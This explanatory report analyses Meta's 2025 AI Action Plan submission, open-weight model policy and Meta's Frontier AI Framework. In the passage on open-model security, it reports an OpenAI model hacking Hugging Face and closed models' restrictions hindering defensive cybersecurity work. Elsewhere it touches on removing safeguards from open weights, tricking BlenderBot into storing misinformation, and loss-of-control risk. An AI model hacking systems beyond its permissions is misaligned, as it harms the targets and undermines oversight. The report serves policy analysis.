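# Meta's March 2025 comments to the White House on the US AI Action Plan

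## What the White House asked and what Meta answered

In March 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sent the White House its recommendations for the AI Action Plan, a national plan on artificial intelligence. The White House had asked the public for ideas, and about ten thousand people and organisations replied. Meta spent most of its reply arguing that the United States should not restrict AI models that anyone can download and run. It also wanted federal agencies to use such models, an executive order to help AI companies fight copyright claims, and relief from differing state laws. The government published the plan in July 2025.

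### The request for comments

President Trump called for the plan in Executive Order 14179, which he signed on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking the Biden administration's main order on AI. The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write the plan. The president's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) began gathering ideas on 6 February by publishing a request for information, a notice that invites the public to comment before the government writes a policy. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, collected the comments.

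NITRD's *Request for Information* (2025) allowed each person or institution to send one response, of at most 15 pages, by 15 March. Responses were voluntary and did not bind the government. The roughly twenty suggested topics include open source development, procurement, intellectual property, regulation and export controls, and Meta's main requests all fit under these. The list also includes risks and safety standards. The wording made clear that the administration favored less regulation, which gave companies that wanted fewer rules good reason to respond. The notice describes Biden's order as a burden on private companies, and one stated purpose of the plan was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering them.

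The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments on 21 March, before the government had released any of them. When NITRD (2025) posted the responses on 24 April, the total had risen to 10,068, even after NITRD had removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request.

The think tank IFP used AI to sort all the responses. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) puts the share from individuals at about 93%, with only 721 responses from organisations. Most of the individual responses were very short and hostile, and around 95% of them concerned AI and copyright. Of the 4,784 separate recommendations that IFP extracted, 156 dealt with open-source AI. Meta's main subject, open-source AI, was therefore a minority interest, and on copyright Meta asked for the opposite of what most of the individuals wanted.

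### Weights, Llama and the words "open source"

A trained language model is largely a very big set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a user's text into a reply. Training, which sets these numbers, is very expensive. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. A developer can also publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone who downloads them can then run the model privately, retrain it for a new purpose or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

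Meta launched Llama, its family of open-weight models, in February 2023. Fortune (2026) credits Llama with giving Meta influence over the wider AI industry, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. A legal limit on publishing weights would therefore have hurt Meta much more than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose best-known models were closed.

Meta calls Llama "open source", but the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the term's definition, says it has no right to. In ordinary software, the term means that anyone may use, study, change and share the code for any purpose. Meta (2024) told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, that Llama's licence prohibits "a range of harmful uses", and offered this as evidence of responsibility. The OSI holds that a licence that restricts uses is not an open source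 licence, whatever the motive.

Training data is the other point of dispute. Fortune (2024) judged that Llama clearly does not meet the definition of open source AI that the OSI published in 2024. Fortune reached the same conclusion about a rival definition from the Linux Foundation, which requires developers to provide information about the training data and let anyone reuse and improve the model.

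Both sides of the dispute over how to define open source AI wrote to OSTP. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that the White House rely on the OSI's definition. The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM and Meta founded, replied to the same request that definitions written for software need modifying before they can work for AI. If the government had decided to favour open source AI and had adopted the OSI's definition, Llama would not have benefited. But a restriction on published weights would have applied to Llama whether or not it counted as open source.

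### How the submission became public

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publicized their proposals, but Meta did not. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, compared the big companies' positions for Fortune on 17 March, two days after the deadline, and could say only that Meta had "presumably" sent something. Within days, Meta gave its text to the technology newsletter Platformer. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* is a critical column, and its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, whose position on model weights was roughly the opposite of Meta's. This is a reason to rely more on the column's direct quotations than on its tone.

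Meta's comments became public with the April release. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School study of the responses, quotes passages ranging from the first page to pages 11–12, so Meta used at least twelve of the fifteen pages it was allowed.

### Open models: leave them alone, export them, buy them

On the first page of its comments, Meta called open source AI "the foundation of continued U.S. leadership", and its central request follows from that claim. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, a summary from the week of the release, reports that Meta called on the government to resist pressure to regulate or restrict open models, because authoritarian states would otherwise fill the gap. For the same reason, Meta opposes export controls (legal limits on sending a technology abroad) on open weights. It says on page 3 that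 such controls would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests". Since anyone can download a file from the open internet, a control on published weights would in effect ban publishing them.

The restrictions Meta argued against had real supporters. Late in 2024, after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used a Llama model, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee pressed for the ENFORCE Act. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, the bill could effectively have stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models. In the same round of comments to OSTP, Anthropic recommended export restrictions on "certain model weights".

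Meta also made an economic case on page 6 of the submission, writing that openness "reduces the barriers to entry to AI" and lowers prices, so that developers who could never afford to train a large model from scratch can still build on one. This seems a real benefit to rivals and start-ups, whatever one thinks of the geopolitics. Carvão and colleagues also attribute to Meta the argument that a large community of outside users makes open models safer by examining them. Platformer found no use of the word "safety" anywhere in the submission, though the argument may well appear there in other words.

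Meta wanted active help as well as freedom from restriction. In the Harvard study's paraphrase, it urged the government to support the export of open models so that American technical standards would spread abroad. In a November 2024 post, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Meta had already predicted that one open standard for AI would emerge worldwide, as happened with the operating systems Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. Because the post predates the Chinese company DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025, it lends some support to the Platformer column's charge that Meta and OpenAI were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had already lobbied for.

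Meta also asked federal agencies to use open models wherever possible, arguing that they are more secure, easier to customise and better suited to national security work. On page 4 it tied the request to the "secure processing of sensitive data". An agency that holds the weights can run the model on its own closed network without sending documents through a vendor's servers. But a vendor can also install a closed model inside a government facility, so it is unclear how much more secure this makes open models. Carvão and colleagues describe Microsoft and Amazon offering the White House this kind of arrangement through cloud services built for classified work, so all three companies recommended that the government buy roughly what they had to offer.

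### The copyright request

AI developers train their models on enormous quantities of text and images, much of it copyrighted. Authors and publishers have sued several of these companies, including Meta. The companies usually defend themselves by claiming fair use, a doctrine in US copyright law that permits some uses of protected work without the owner's consent. Meta asked President Trump to declare by executive order that training is fair use.

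The two press accounts differ on what the order would cover. Platformer reports that Meta asked about "copyrighted data", while PYMNTS reports that it asked about "public data". Most text on the open web is both, so the difference is small for much of the material. It could matter a great deal for books that a company obtained from a pirate library, which are under copyright but not public in the ordinary sense.

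OpenAI also wanted a firm declaration and argued that China would win without one. On the other side, more than 400 people from Hollywood signed a submission asking Trump to leave copyright protection unchanged and let AI companies negotiate licences like everyone else.

An executive order could not have done most of what Meta wanted. Fair use is part of the Copyright Act, and judges apply it case by case. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and how the copying affects the market for the original. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It cannot amend a statute, and a judge hearing an author's suit against Meta would not have to follow it.

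The president can decide which side the government takes. He can tell the Justice Department to file briefs supporting the AI companies, and a judge may find such a brief persuasive. The Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group with Big Tech backing, later made a request that was smaller than Meta's and better suited to the president's powers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025), the group asked in October 2025 for an order directing the Justice and Commerce departments to oppose large classes of plaintiffs in copyright suits and to argue against heavily compounded damages.

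### The request about state laws

Near the end of its submission, Meta warned that differing state rules on AI would raise the cost of compliance, slow innovation and result in "an unworkable regulatory environment". According to Meyer, over 700 state bills on AI were in circulation at the time. Open-weight developers have an extra reason to dislike differing state rules, because they cannot withdraw a model from one state after publishing its weights, whereas a company that sells access to a model can withdraw the service there.

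Carvão and colleagues describe Meta's position as a call for federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. "Preemption" is their term. In the words they quote on this point, Meta describes the problem but doesn't name a remedy.

An executive order could do little here too, so Meta needed Congress to get what it wanted from the states. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but the federal law has to come from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. A president cannot void a state statute by order. He can have the Justice Department challenge state laws in court, and he can ask agencies to look for powers they already hold, though those powers may be narrow. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock considers whether the Federal Communications Commission could use its authority over telecommunications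 to preempt state AI laws, and thinks any broad preemption on that basis is unlikely to be lawful.

### Meta among the other companies

The Harvard study is the fullest comparison of Meta's answer with the others. It is based on a close reading of 45 submissions: 16 from large technology companies, including Meta, and the rest from smaller technology firms, venture capital investors, industry associations, companies outside technology, universities and advocacy groups. It classifies them using six "worldviews" from an earlier paper that Carvão co-wrote. It classes Meta as both an "accelerationist", meaning that it favours speed and light regulation, and an "open AI innovator". OpenAI and Amazon are also classed as accelerationists, and IBM as an open AI innovator.

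They then had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, label all 10,068 comments. In a trial run, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo gave the same label about 99% of the time for the kind of institution that had written a comment, and about 85% of the time for its worldview. They chose Gemini because it was cheaper. Gemini discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, and could give each of the remaining 9,583 a primary and a secondary worldview. They corrected a few mistakes by hand.

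The paper gives the machine's results by group and does not print its label for Meta, so "accelerationist" and "open AI innovator" rest on the human reading. The machine labels would be weak evidence about a single company anyway, because agreement between two models doesn't show that their labels are correct. Meta's submission also fits three of the descriptions in Gemini's instructions, but Gemini could assign only two labels. The instructions list "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase and "open weights" as typical of an open AI innovator, and they require Gemini to classify any comment that stresses American leadership in international competition as a "national security hawk".

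The close reading is more useful, mainly because it separates the requests Meta shared with its industry from the one that divided it. Like Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investors at Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal preemption of state laws, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, pointed to the work state legislatures were already doing on fairness.

The companies disagreed about open models. IBM argued much as Meta did, and the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare asked the government to permit the "free global transfer" of open-source models. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) also lists the French developer Mistral as a supporter. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one and said the country needed both. Carvão and colleagues list Anthropic and Amazon as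 opponents. Anthropic's request for export restrictions on some weights is direct evidence of this, but the evidence for Amazon is thin because the line they quote is about using AI to improve cyber defence and doesn't mention open models.

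## The submission's view of risk, tested against outside evidence

Meta's case for leaving open models alone is mostly a prediction about China. The passages that Platformer quotes from the submission, together with Meta's post of November 2024, give an argument with four steps:

1. Developers around the world will build on some open model, whatever the United States does.
2. If American companies cannot publish theirs, that model will be a Chinese one, such as DeepSeek's.
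3. A Chinese standard would spread authoritarian values.
4. Export controls on open models would therefore harm American security.

Meta makes the second and third steps of the argument in one sentence of the submission, saying that controls would end up "allowing Chinese companies like DeepSeek to set the AI standard" and "embedding authoritarian values in the global tech ecosystem". The first is the prediction Meta made in the November post. Meta also claimed that open models are more secure and better suited to national security work.

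All four steps concern the danger of restricting models. None concerns what someone might do with one.

### What Meta told the government about danger

How often a submission uses the word "safety" is a poor measure of a company's concern about risk. Platformer could not find the word in Meta's submission, and it appears only once each in OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic (2025) wrote at length about biological weapons, cyber risks and model theft, yet Platformer found that it used the word only in connection with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department. Every company had a reason to choose other words, because Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" the month before.

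If the count is right, Meta cannot have mentioned the AI Safety Institute by name, even though it had asked the government to fund the institute a year earlier. Platformer also reports that Meta didn't mention that researchers building tools for the Chinese military had used Llama, which seems the more serious omission in an argument about China.

The request for funding comes from Meta's March 2024 comments to the NTIA, which run to 48 pages and discuss risk at length. Meta conceded that flaws in open models can be harder to fix, because the developer cannot patch copies held by others. It also conceded that a skilled developer could remove the safeguards, and that a capable adversary could defeat any method it knew of for regaining control of published weights. It thought hostile states would probably use such weights, as they use any other technology.

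Meta also said that more than 350 people had tried to provoke harmful output from Llama 2, and that it had tested whether the model could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It said it had limited access to Audiobox, an audio generator, because people might use it to impersonate voices.

Even so, Meta ranked the risks in 2024 much as it did in 2025. When the NTIA asked which risks were most severe, Meta answered that the worst would be the US restricting open models while other countries kept developing theirs.

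The two documents differ partly because Meta was answering different questions. The NTIA asked about risk directly and in detail, whereas OSTP asked for policy ideas and had said it meant to remove burdens. The change of emphasis is therefore only weak evidence that Meta had stopped worrying about misuse.

In its comments to the White House, Anthropic treated AI risk as a matter of national security. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, develop tests for dangerous capabilities and give the testers classified computing facilities. Its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic argued that the government should require developers to test their systems if there was evidence of critical risks, and that officials first needed the means to gather that evidence.

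Anthropic's example of an open model was DeepSeek's R1, which answered most questions about biological weapons even when the wording made the malicious intent clear. The company added that R1 lacked capabilities that directly mattered to national security.

### Export rules on published weights

No American export rule restricted published weights when Meta wrote. The Biden administration had issued a new control on model weights a week before leaving office in January 2025, but the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, limited it to "certain advanced closed-weight" models. Companies would need a licence to send such weights abroad, and officials would normally refuse one for countries outside a favoured group. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains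 that published weights were not covered because the export regulations exclude published software and technology. The control did apply to some models that a developer had heavily retrained from an open one.

Another law firm's summary, Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), describes a further exemption for any closed model less powerful than the best open one, however much computing power its training had taken. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. The officials who wrote the rule had in effect accepted that there is little point in restricting a closed model when anyone can download a more powerful one. They also shared Meta's larger aim. The White House's fact sheet for the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called it essential that the world's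 AI run "on American rails".

Even this limited control did not last. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Bureau announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to begin on 15 May 2025.

The ENFORCE Act, a proposed law that might have blocked open-weight releases, had lapsed when the old Congress ended in January 2025. Its supporters could reintroduce it, so Meta had some reason to worry, but Meta was arguing against a restriction that was only a possibility. Anthropic's request for limits on "certain model weights" may not have threatened open models at all. The specific measures Anthropic listed under that request concern chips and enforcement, and the control the Bureau had just issued covered only closed weights.

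Meta's 2024 comments cite two precedents for the harm such a restriction could do. The United States limited exports of encryption in early web browsers, then later dropped many of those limits. It also restricted dealings with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, and some American firms then stayed away from meetings on 5G standards because they were unsure what the rules allowed. The Huawei case is closer to Meta's fear, since a measure aimed at a Chinese company ended up helping the company. However, companies negotiate telecommunications standards in committees, whereas an AI model becomes a standard only if enough developers choose it.

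### What the evidence shows about competition

The first step of Meta's argument has a plausible mechanism. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that open tools are cheap to obtain and easy to modify, so start-ups and researchers are likely to build on them. They write for the investor Andreessen Horowitz, and Microsoft (2026) published a letter that makes a similar case for a strong open ecosystem. Both companies have money at stake in AI, but support also comes from outside business. Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute, told OSTP that open innovation was a "strategic advantage".

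The world won't necessarily settle on one model. Android, one of Meta's two examples, shares the phone market with Apple's closed system. Developers can also usually switch language models more easily than a phone maker can switch operating systems, so any lead would be less durable than Meta's comparison implies.

Meta's own adoption figure is hard to interpret. Meta's *AI for all*, a paid message on the news site Axios, puts Llama's downloads at more than a billion. One developer can download a model many times, and automated systems routinely do, so the figure does not measure how many products run on Llama. A running total also cannot fall, so it would not show developers leaving for a competitor.

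By 2026 Chinese companies led in open-weight models. A news report on the site of WDEZ, an American radio station, describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as rivals to the top American systems. This supports the second step of the argument more strongly than anything available in 2024, when Meta's comments to the NTIA listed capable open models from France and the United Arab Emirates as well as China. However, it is evidence of the models' quality, which does not guarantee that developers worldwide will build on them.

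The Chinese lead is also a problem for Meta's conclusion. The United States had never restricted published weights, so something other than export controls must explain the lead. American developers' own choices may be one cause, since Meta itself kept its larger Muse Spark model closed. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg blamed American disadvantages that include access to training data. Export controls would probably have made the American position worse, but how much worse is guesswork.

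The third step, on values, has some direct evidence. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025), Anthropic's head of policy, told a House committee on the company's behalf that R1 "consistently exhibited pro-CCP bias", meaning bias towards the Chinese Communist Party, but he gave no figures. Such a bias could matter a lot, because many people will use a model without changing it. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to change its politics, just as they can to remove its safeguards. Meta cannot easily claim that Llama will keep its American values wherever it is used while accepting that a skilled user can remove its protections.

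### What the evidence shows about misuse

None of this settles whether open models help people do harm. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article from November 2024, described a paper by six Chinese researchers whose institutions included two under the army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers retrained Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model, on 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, which they built to process intelligence and answer military questions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train interference strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

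Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The policy banned military use, but RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that such a ban is hard to enforce once a model is public. Meta has since offered Llama to the American government and, as its *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) sets out, to allied governments. So the ban now matters most for hostile armies, which are the least likely to obey it.

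Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, raised a different objection, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most such models. That is a reason to doubt that ChatBIT was very capable, but the comparison is a little unfair. Meta had already paid to train Llama on an enormous amount of text, and retraining it takes far less, which is the main attraction of starting from an open model.

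How much ChatBIT helped the Chinese army is unknown. Its makers claimed that it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but they did not define that measure or say whether ChatBIT was in service. Reuters could not confirm its abilities. ChatBIT shows that a foreign army can ignore Meta's licence. Anyone arguing for export controls would also have to show that Llama gave the army something it could not get elsewhere, which becomes harder as China's own open models improve.

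In its 2024 comments, Meta calls this comparison "marginal risk", a method it takes from researchers at Stanford. Marginal risk is the harm an open model makes possible beyond what existing technology and closed models already allow. Meta's example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software. Criminals did this long before language models existed, and Meta argues that a model that writes such emails does not necessarily add to the danger.

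The method is sensible, but it has a loophole. Once a company publishes a capable model, the next company can treat it as the baseline. A series of releases could then add a great deal of risk even if each one added only a little.

In his answers, Clark reported that Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to R1-0528, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. Specialists had rated the questions as concerning. R1-0528 refused only 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. DeepSeek's model was clearly more compliant. The congresswoman who questioned Clark had said that American models refuse consistently, but the Claude models did not refuse about half the questions. The test was small, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter controls on chips for China.

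The bigger limitation is that the test counted refusals and did not measure whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon. Clark wrote that the R1 models created no materially new national security risk. Refusals also offer less protection in an open model, because users can retrain it to stop refusing. The risk from published weights therefore depends mainly on what the model can do without its safeguards. Clark's reassurance on that point now looks outdated, because Anthropic placed R1-0528 about six months behind the American frontier in most areas, and the Chinese open models of 2026 are much stronger.

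Closed models are not perfectly safe either. Meta told the NTIA that thieves or insiders could take the weights, and that users can get around the safeguards on a company's servers. Anthropic also worried about theft, and warned OSTP that losing a single frontier model could seriously damage the export control system. Meta concluded that nobody should rely on secrecy, whereas Anthropic wanted the government to help laboratories improve their security. Anthropic's conclusion seems better when a model is really dangerous, since risking the theft of its weights is better than publishing them.

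### Whether open models are more secure

Meta offered federal agencies control over data. That control also matters in medicine because, as Meta noted in 2024, open models let users keep clinical records on their own machines. Meta also argued that outside scrutiny improves security. IBM made the same argument to OSTP, Washington Technology reports, and expected outsiders to help find and patch flaws.

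This works well for ordinary software, because maintainers can send out a correction for users to install. With a language model, the correction often has to wait for the next version. Researchers found ways to trick BlenderBot 2, an early Meta chatbot, into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. Outside scrutiny helped Meta build a better model, but anyone still running the old version would have kept the flaw.

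A 2026 incident offers better support for Meta's view. WDEZ reports that after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Limits intended to stop attackers had hindered a defender. But attackers can use unrestricted models too, and one incident cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more from them.

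### Restricting only models found dangerous

The government could also test the most capable models and restrict only those that prove dangerous. Several people and organisations came close to recommending this. IFP (2025) asked OSTP to support American open source AI and to build a fast system for national security testing. Clark did not endorse licensing open models when asked whether Congress should consider it, but said the government should be able to test any frontier model, open or closed. In 2024 the NTIA called for closer monitoring of risks from the largest open models.

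In its comments that year, Meta accepted part of this position. It agreed that developers should not publish every model, and wanted NIST, the federal standards agency, to help establish common tests and thresholds. But it thought compulsory benchmarks were premature and wanted developers to keep deciding whether to release their models.

MIT's computer science laboratory fairly objected in its comments to OSTP that neither open nor closed licensing will keep AI from "determined, well-resourced adversaries". A government may be able to train its own model or steal one. But many people who might misuse a model lack those resources, and a company's decision not to publish it could be a real obstacle for them.

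Timing is a harder problem because nobody can recall published weights. A test can prevent harm only if it comes before release, and testers have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Meta said in 2024 that testers need the weights themselves to imitate a hostile state. Congress could require pre-release tests of American developers, although the voluntary federal review that the White House completed in 2026 apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

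American officials would usually have to wait for a Chinese developer to publish its model. Restricting a dangerous American model would therefore give them time until a foreign developer released an equally capable one. Anthropic's 2025 estimates suggest a delay of about six months, though the delay may well be shorter now. That could be long enough to repair some vulnerable software, but probably not to prepare for a new biological threat.

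## How the submission fits Meta's Frontier AI Framework

Meta had already adopted a private version of this approach, its Frontier AI Framework. This company policy covers when Meta would withhold a model, or stop developing it, because the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta (2025) published version 1.1 on 3 February 2025, about six weeks before the White House deadline. It had promised to write such a policy in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and be open about them.

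### From outcomes to thresholds

Meta starts with harms rather than abilities, because the same knowledge of biology can help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. The framework lists six outcomes to prevent. Three concern cybersecurity: an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, automated attacks on unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, and fraud that does widespread economic damage. The other three are unskilled people obtaining known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, skilled groups obtaining high-impact biological weapons, and skilled groups developing new ones.

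An outcome has to meet four criteria to be on the list:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace how a model might lead to it, and can simulate at least part of that path.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can already bring it about with existing tools, at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker or for the same cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or could not feasibly prevent them once the outcome had occurred.

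The "net new" criterion matters most for open models. It compares a model with existing tools, including models that other companies have released, so the list of outcomes could get shorter as AI improves. Meta said it might remove outcomes that no longer met the criteria. The criterion also takes into account the kind of attacker, which limits this somewhat, because a weapon that a state laboratory can already make could still be net new for a few amateurs.

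For each catastrophic outcome, Meta writes one or more threat scenarios, which describe how a particular kind of attacker might use a model. In one, a small group with little skill carries out complex biological laboratory work. Each scenario covers an essential part of the path to the outcome, so if a model cannot get the attackers through that part, Meta concludes that the model cannot cause the outcome.

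Meta then tests an early version of the model for the abilities the scenario requires, such as reproducing a complete laboratory protocol. If the model does badly, training continues. If it does well, Meta runs further tests, which may include an uplift study. This is an experiment that compares people who have the model with a control group who have only existing resources. The results determine which of three thresholds applies:

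| Threshold | What the model does | What Meta does | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It "would uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | "Stop development" | A small number of experts |
| High | It gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario but does not enable one | "Do not release" | A core research team |
| Moderate | It gives no significant uplift | "Release" | Depends on the kind of release |

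A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not happen without that model. Even then, the stop may be temporary. Meta would look for mitigations and check whether other barriers still prevented the catastrophe. If it found such barriers, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios, and the model's rating could move down to high. A model rated high could move down to moderate and be released if Meta found good enough mitigations.

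Meta sets no numerical threshold for "significant". In a footnote, it concedes that the science of evaluation cannot yet supply "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Instead, experts discuss the evidence and senior managers approve the final assessment. The concession is candid and probably accurate for early 2025, but without a numerical threshold, two careful people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether Meta may publish the model. It would also be very hard for an outsider to show that Meta had broken its own rule.

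### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, Meta tests a new model on the scenario in which amateurs attempt complex laboratory work. Volunteers with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models complete 10% of a set of harmless stand-in tasks, while volunteers who also have the new model complete 40%. Nothing comparable to the new model is publicly available. Meta's managers would probably call the gain of 30 percentage points significant, in which case the model would be high-risk and Meta would not release it.

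A month later, a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and Meta repeats the study. The framework counts "existing AI models" among the control group's resources, so the control group can now use the rival's model, and both groups complete 40% of the tasks. The measured uplift has fallen to zero, although Meta's model has not changed. Meta could now rate its model moderate risk and publish it.

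The change could be larger for a more dangerous model. If Meta's model were the only one that enabled the scenario, and Meta could not mitigate the risk, the model would be rated critical. Once a rival published an equally capable model, Meta's would no longer uniquely enable the scenario, so it would not meet the critical threshold. It would not meet the high threshold either, since that covers models that fall short of enabling a scenario. Read literally, the framework could let a model go from "Stop development" to "Release" because of what another company did. Meta's managers would still have to approve the release, and they might well refuse.

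There is a reasonable argument for publishing the model in the original example, since withholding it protects very few people if anyone can download an identical one from a rival. But this depends on the rival's model remaining available. If the rival had only sold access through its own servers, it could have strengthened its safeguards or withdrawn the model the following week. The framework's definition of an uplift study does not distinguish between open and closed existing models, so Meta could treat a temporary danger as the baseline and make it permanent by publishing its own model.

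Meta says it may re-evaluate models when it revises the framework, but re-evaluating a published model would only change its rating, since Meta cannot recall the weights. Mistakenly withholding a model is much easier to correct, because the company can publish it later.

### Comparing the two documents

Whether the submission cites the framework is unconfirmed. None of the passages quoted by Platformer, PYMNTS or the Harvard study mentions it. If Platformer is right that the word "safety" never appears, the submission does not give the full name of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but it could still name the framework.

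The submission and the framework both leave release decisions to Meta. Under the framework, a leadership team at Meta approves a release, orders more tests or requires more mitigations. Outside experts take part where Meta considers it appropriate, but they have no veto. In the submission, Meta asked the government not to restrict open models, which would keep these decisions with the company. Meta had taken the same position in 2024, when, according to the technology news site The Decoder, it argued for a "spectrum of openness" on which each developer would choose its own place.

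The documents differ most in the risks they address. The framework covers the danger that someone uses Meta's model to attack a network or make a weapon, while the quoted parts of the submission warn that the world may build on a Chinese model. The framework does cover hostile governments, since its scenarios include state attackers as well as private ones. It also lists sanctions screening and "geogating" (blocking users by location) as possible mitigations. These are a company's equivalent of export controls, and they have the same weakness once the weights are public, because someone in a permitted country can pass on the file.

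Meta stresses benefits in both documents. In the framework, it says it will weigh benefits against risks for any model below the critical threshold, and concedes that both are hard to quantify. The benefits it describes in the submission are larger and more national, including American leadership and lower costs for developers.

Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the post that launched the framework, makes much the same case as the submission, though the framework's main text does not mention China. In the post, Meta wrote that "open sourcing AI is not optional" and called it essential to America's lead in technology, economic growth and national security. Meta presented the argument for openness together with the thresholds for withholding models, and apparently saw no conflict between them.

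### Whether Meta contradicted itself

In February, Meta accepted that some models could be too dangerous to release, and in March it told the government that restricting open models would harm the United States. Someone who read only these two positions might suspect a contradiction. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, had already noted the contrast with Meta's publicity for open models, and calls the framework "a refreshing concession".

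The positions are compatible, though, because the framework covers when Meta should withhold a model, while the submission covers whether the government should be able to force it to. A company can consistently believe that some models should stay private and that it is the best judge of which ones. This reading fits the evidence better than a change of mind within six weeks, especially since Meta had held both views in 2024.

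Meta's position has two difficulties. The framework binds only Meta, so a policy of no restrictions relies on every other American developer being at least as careful. The argument about China, as quoted, also applies no matter how dangerous a model is. If withholding American models lets DeepSeek dominate worldwide, then withholding a high-risk Llama would do so too. The framework implies that Meta should accept that outcome at some level of danger, but the quoted parts of the submission do not.

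Meta could have used the framework to strengthen its case against export controls. Senator Josh Hawley had recently introduced a bill to ban the export of all AI models to China, including open ones, regardless of risk. Like Meta, Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes such controls, partly because checking every user's identity would destroy open access. It recommends assessing each model's risks and limiting the more dangerous ones to vetted researchers, an approach it compares to Meta's framework. But it also calls for independent oversight by the government or an industry body, because a company that profits from a release has a conflict of interest. Under that proposal, Meta would no longer have the final say over releasing its models.

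### Criticisms of the framework

The Center for AI Policy objected that Meta had considered only misuse. A model that acts with some independence might cause a catastrophe that no attacker intended, and companies were already building such systems, known as agents. Meta's best reply was the "plausible" criterion, which requires a scenario that testers can simulate. An attacker who wants a weapon is easier to simulate than a loss of control over AI. But being hard to measure is a weak reason to leave a risk out entirely, and Meta added loss of control in 2026.

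The group also found "uniquely enable" unclear. It asked whether a model would still meet the test if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. The framework's glossary confirms the group's fear about other models, because a model does not meet the test if the scenario would happen without it. For human experts, the answer depends on the scenario. If the attackers are amateurs, it should not matter that a few experts could make the weapon themselves.

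A related complaint was that Meta looks for all the abilities a scenario requires, so it could miss a model that helps with one important step. The complaint is partly unfair, since the "high" risk threshold covers models that greatly improve performance on key tasks. But Meta uses the early tests to decide which models need closer study, so a model that is excellent at one step and poor at the rest might never reach an uplift study.

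The high and critical thresholds would look the same to the public, because Meta would not release a model that reached either one and would try to mitigate the risk in both cases. At the critical threshold, however, Meta would stop training the model and give fewer people access to its weights. This would keep the model from becoming more capable and make theft less likely. These precautions are worthwhile, but people outside Meta could not easily tell whether the company had taken them.

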